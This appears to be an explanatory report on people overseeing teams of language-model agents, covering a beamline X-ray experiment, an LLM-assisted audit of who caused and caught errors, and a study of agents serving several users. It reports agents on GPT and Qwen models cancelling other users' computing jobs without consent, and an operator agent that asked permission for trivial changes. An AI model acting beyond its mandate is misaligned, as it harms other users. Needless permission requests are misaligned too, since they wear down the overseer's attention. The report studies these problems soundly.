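Researchers simulate people because studies with real people take a long time. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), 13 people worked with a language model on plans for a multi-agent system. Each person tried four tasks on each of two systems, for about 100 attempts in all, and the study took each person between 70 and 171 minutes. The main comparison in HAS-Bench needed nearly 4,000 attempts. The participants were also unusually wary users, rating their trust in language models' answers at 3.6 out of 7 and their habit of checking them at 5.3.

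People in that study had a role close to the planner's, but they steered the agents instead of replacing one. A direct test of substitution would give a person the same inputs, tools and deadlines as one agent, as the drone experiments did with the pilot, and measure how the whole pipeline performed.

### One scientist and a team of agents

A real scientist has worked with language-model agents on a physical experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions at one of the laboratory's X-ray beamlines, totaling more than 50 active hours. The main sample was a film of tiny semiconductor rods, and the scientist wanted to map how the rods lined up in different parts of the film.

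The beam measures one small spot at a time, so the team had to keep choosing where to look next. The agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, had fixed roles:

- The lead turned the scientist's aims into tasks for the others.
- The operator moved the sample and took the measurements.
- The analyst extracted information from the X-ray patterns.
- The steering agent used a statistical model to choose the next spot.
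- The writer plotted the results as they came in.

Established scientific software did the underlying calculations. An autonomous experiment of this kind used to need three experts, so the agents were doing work that people once did. The scientist mostly set the aims and looked at the results, and could message any agent directly.

Setup took about two hours per session, whereas setting up a basic autonomous experiment had previously taken about six. When the scientist asked for a change, such as a new objective or search area, the first measurement under the new settings came a median of 22 minutes later.

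The table adds up the three sessions. The specialists are all the agents except the lead.

| | Scientist | Lead agent | Specialist agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas proposed | 329 (21%) | 853 (53%) | 414 (26%) |
| Decisions made | 557 (34%) | 921 (56%) | 155 (9%) |
| Errors introduced | 21 (5%) | 190 (48%) | 145 (37%) |
| Errors caught | 57 (15%) | 176 (45%) | 159 (41%) |
| Errors fixed | 1 | 74 | 70 |

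The audit could not trace the source of the error in 36 of the 392 corrections. The last row counts only fixes that somebody reported in a separate message. Many of the other errors needed no fix, because they were mistaken statements that had not affected the code or settings.

The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text but made about a third of the decisions. The scientist also made slightly more than half of the decisions that participants made about each other's ideas. The scientist's ideas were more likely than the agents' to lead to a change in the code.

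### Who caught which errors

Depending on the session, between 59% and 68% of corrections involved more than one participant in making, catching or fixing the error. In one case, the team had set the smallest distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead had checked that the setting was there. The scientist noticed from the writer's plot that the setting had no effect, because the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The steering agent then found the fault in its program and corrected it.

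The scientist also caught other errors of the same kind. Measurements had drifted towards areas with the wrong arrangement of rods, and the analysis had assigned directions to rods where the data contained no valid signal. The agents caught the scientist's slips, including a wrong data folder and a number off by a factor of ten. Luthra and colleagues describe the two as complementary, since agents usually found problems in code and logs, while the scientist checked whether the results made physical sense. The scientist's knowledge of physics was independent of the agents, but the plots came from one of them, so a misleading plot could have hidden an error from both the scientist and the agents.

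In the second session, the lead had a much shorter memory than in the other two, and the software compressed its record of the conversation 21 times. The specialists caught 59% of the lead's errors in that session, compared with 25% to 30% in the others. The scientist caught 5%. Many of these errors concerned the specialists' own programs, and a person watching the plots would have had little chance of spotting such errors.

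The scientist had time to intervene effectively. A badly chosen measurement wastes beam time, but the team can usually repeat it, although the beam can sometimes alter a sample permanently. For more urgent problems, the motors had built-in limits, and the scientist could immediately cut the agents off by closing the program that connected them to the beamline, without first diagnosing the problem. The operator agent was overly cautious and asked permission even to change a sample's name slightly. Over a longer period, such requests could wear down the scientist's attention, as they do with users of coding agents.

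A person could still take over by typing commands into the beamline's ordinary control software. But the audit lists only one fix by the scientist, to the connecting program. The scientist's influence came from having their own role and depended little on being able to fill the agents' roles.

### How the audit worked

Luthra and colleagues kept every message between the participants and used language models to reconstruct who had done what:

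1. Two raters labelled the purpose of each message without knowing who had sent it.
2. Two separate passes listed the ideas, decisions, findings and corrections in the messages.
3. The software linked related events, such as an error, the message that exposed it and the fix. A link counted only if two of three verifiers accepted it.

All the raters and verifiers in these steps were copies of Claude Opus 5.5. Human annotators and two OpenAI models then checked samples of the results. For labels, the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

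κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often two raters agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance, so κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two human annotators agreed on the main purpose of 57% of 60 messages, compared with about 19% expected by chance, which gives a κ of 0.47. Claude's labels matched each annotator's about equally well (κ of 0.44 and 0.48), but matched the OpenAI models' much better (0.68 and 0.71). The models may follow written definitions more strictly than people do, or they may share biases.

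The finding that most corrections involved several participants is fairly well supported. A human annotator confirmed 18 of 21 complete chains from error to fix, and the share of corrections with several participants barely changed when the researchers counted only chains that both OpenAI models accepted. The annotator confirmed only 8 of 13 randomly chosen decision chains, so the figures on how ideas became decisions are less reliable.

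More seriously, the audit could find an error only if somebody had corrected it. The scientist made 15% of the catches, but nobody knows what share of all errors that was. Measuring that share would require planting faults. The results also come from one scientist at one beamline, and a less experienced person might have missed the drift or the false signals.

Agent teams without such a person often overlook evidence they already have. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The median gap between the original fault and its visible result was about two-thirds of the run. An independent reader would have 40 minutes to find the evidence in an hour-long run, but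 only 40 seconds in a one-minute run.

The same study gives a reason for caution about late takeovers. Resetting the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Someone who takes over an agent's role mid-run may likewise inherit a bad plan and carry it out.

### Several people, each with their own agent

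Every agent at the beamline worked for the same scientist. Increasingly, agents share resources with agents that work for other people. When they do, a user's authority over one agent covers only part of what happens.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that coordinated every user's requests with a group of agents that each served one user. The comparison covered 77 scenarios, and the separate agents could usually message one another. Scripted requests stood in for the users, so nobody could step in when things went wrong.

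In one set of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result, while a team of separate agents that could talk achieved 30%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. As the number of Sonnet 5 agents in a team rose from 4 to 16, the share that took any action fell from 66% to 10%.

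Agents running on GPT and Qwen models also cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. These runs usually scored higher overall than runs of the same scenario without interference, but that did little for the users whose jobs were cancelled. Users could not prevent this by taking over their own agents, because the decision is made by someone else's agent.

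Other scenarios involved group orders and bookings in which one user had a specific request, such as eating early because of medication. A coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as a team did. Among completed team runs, the user's agent sent the request to the agent that placed the order in 94% to 99%, but that agent had the request in its working context when it committed in only 47% to 67%. The rest of the time, it had acted before reading its messages.

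Paliskara and colleagues found remedies, but each suited a particular setting. A lead agent told to rank jobs by value helped with the computing budget. In a simulated clinic that had to fit in urgent patients, stricter instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above its coordinator's 84.3%.

For the group orders, the best simple fix was a software rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. When the researchers reran orders in which the team had ignored the request, Opus 5 agents honoured it 73% of the time with the rule and 45.5% without it. Sonnet 5 agents honoured it 62% of the time with the rule and 30% without it. Like the bank's queue in the supplier-payment example, the rule delays an irreversible step until information that has already arrived can affect it.
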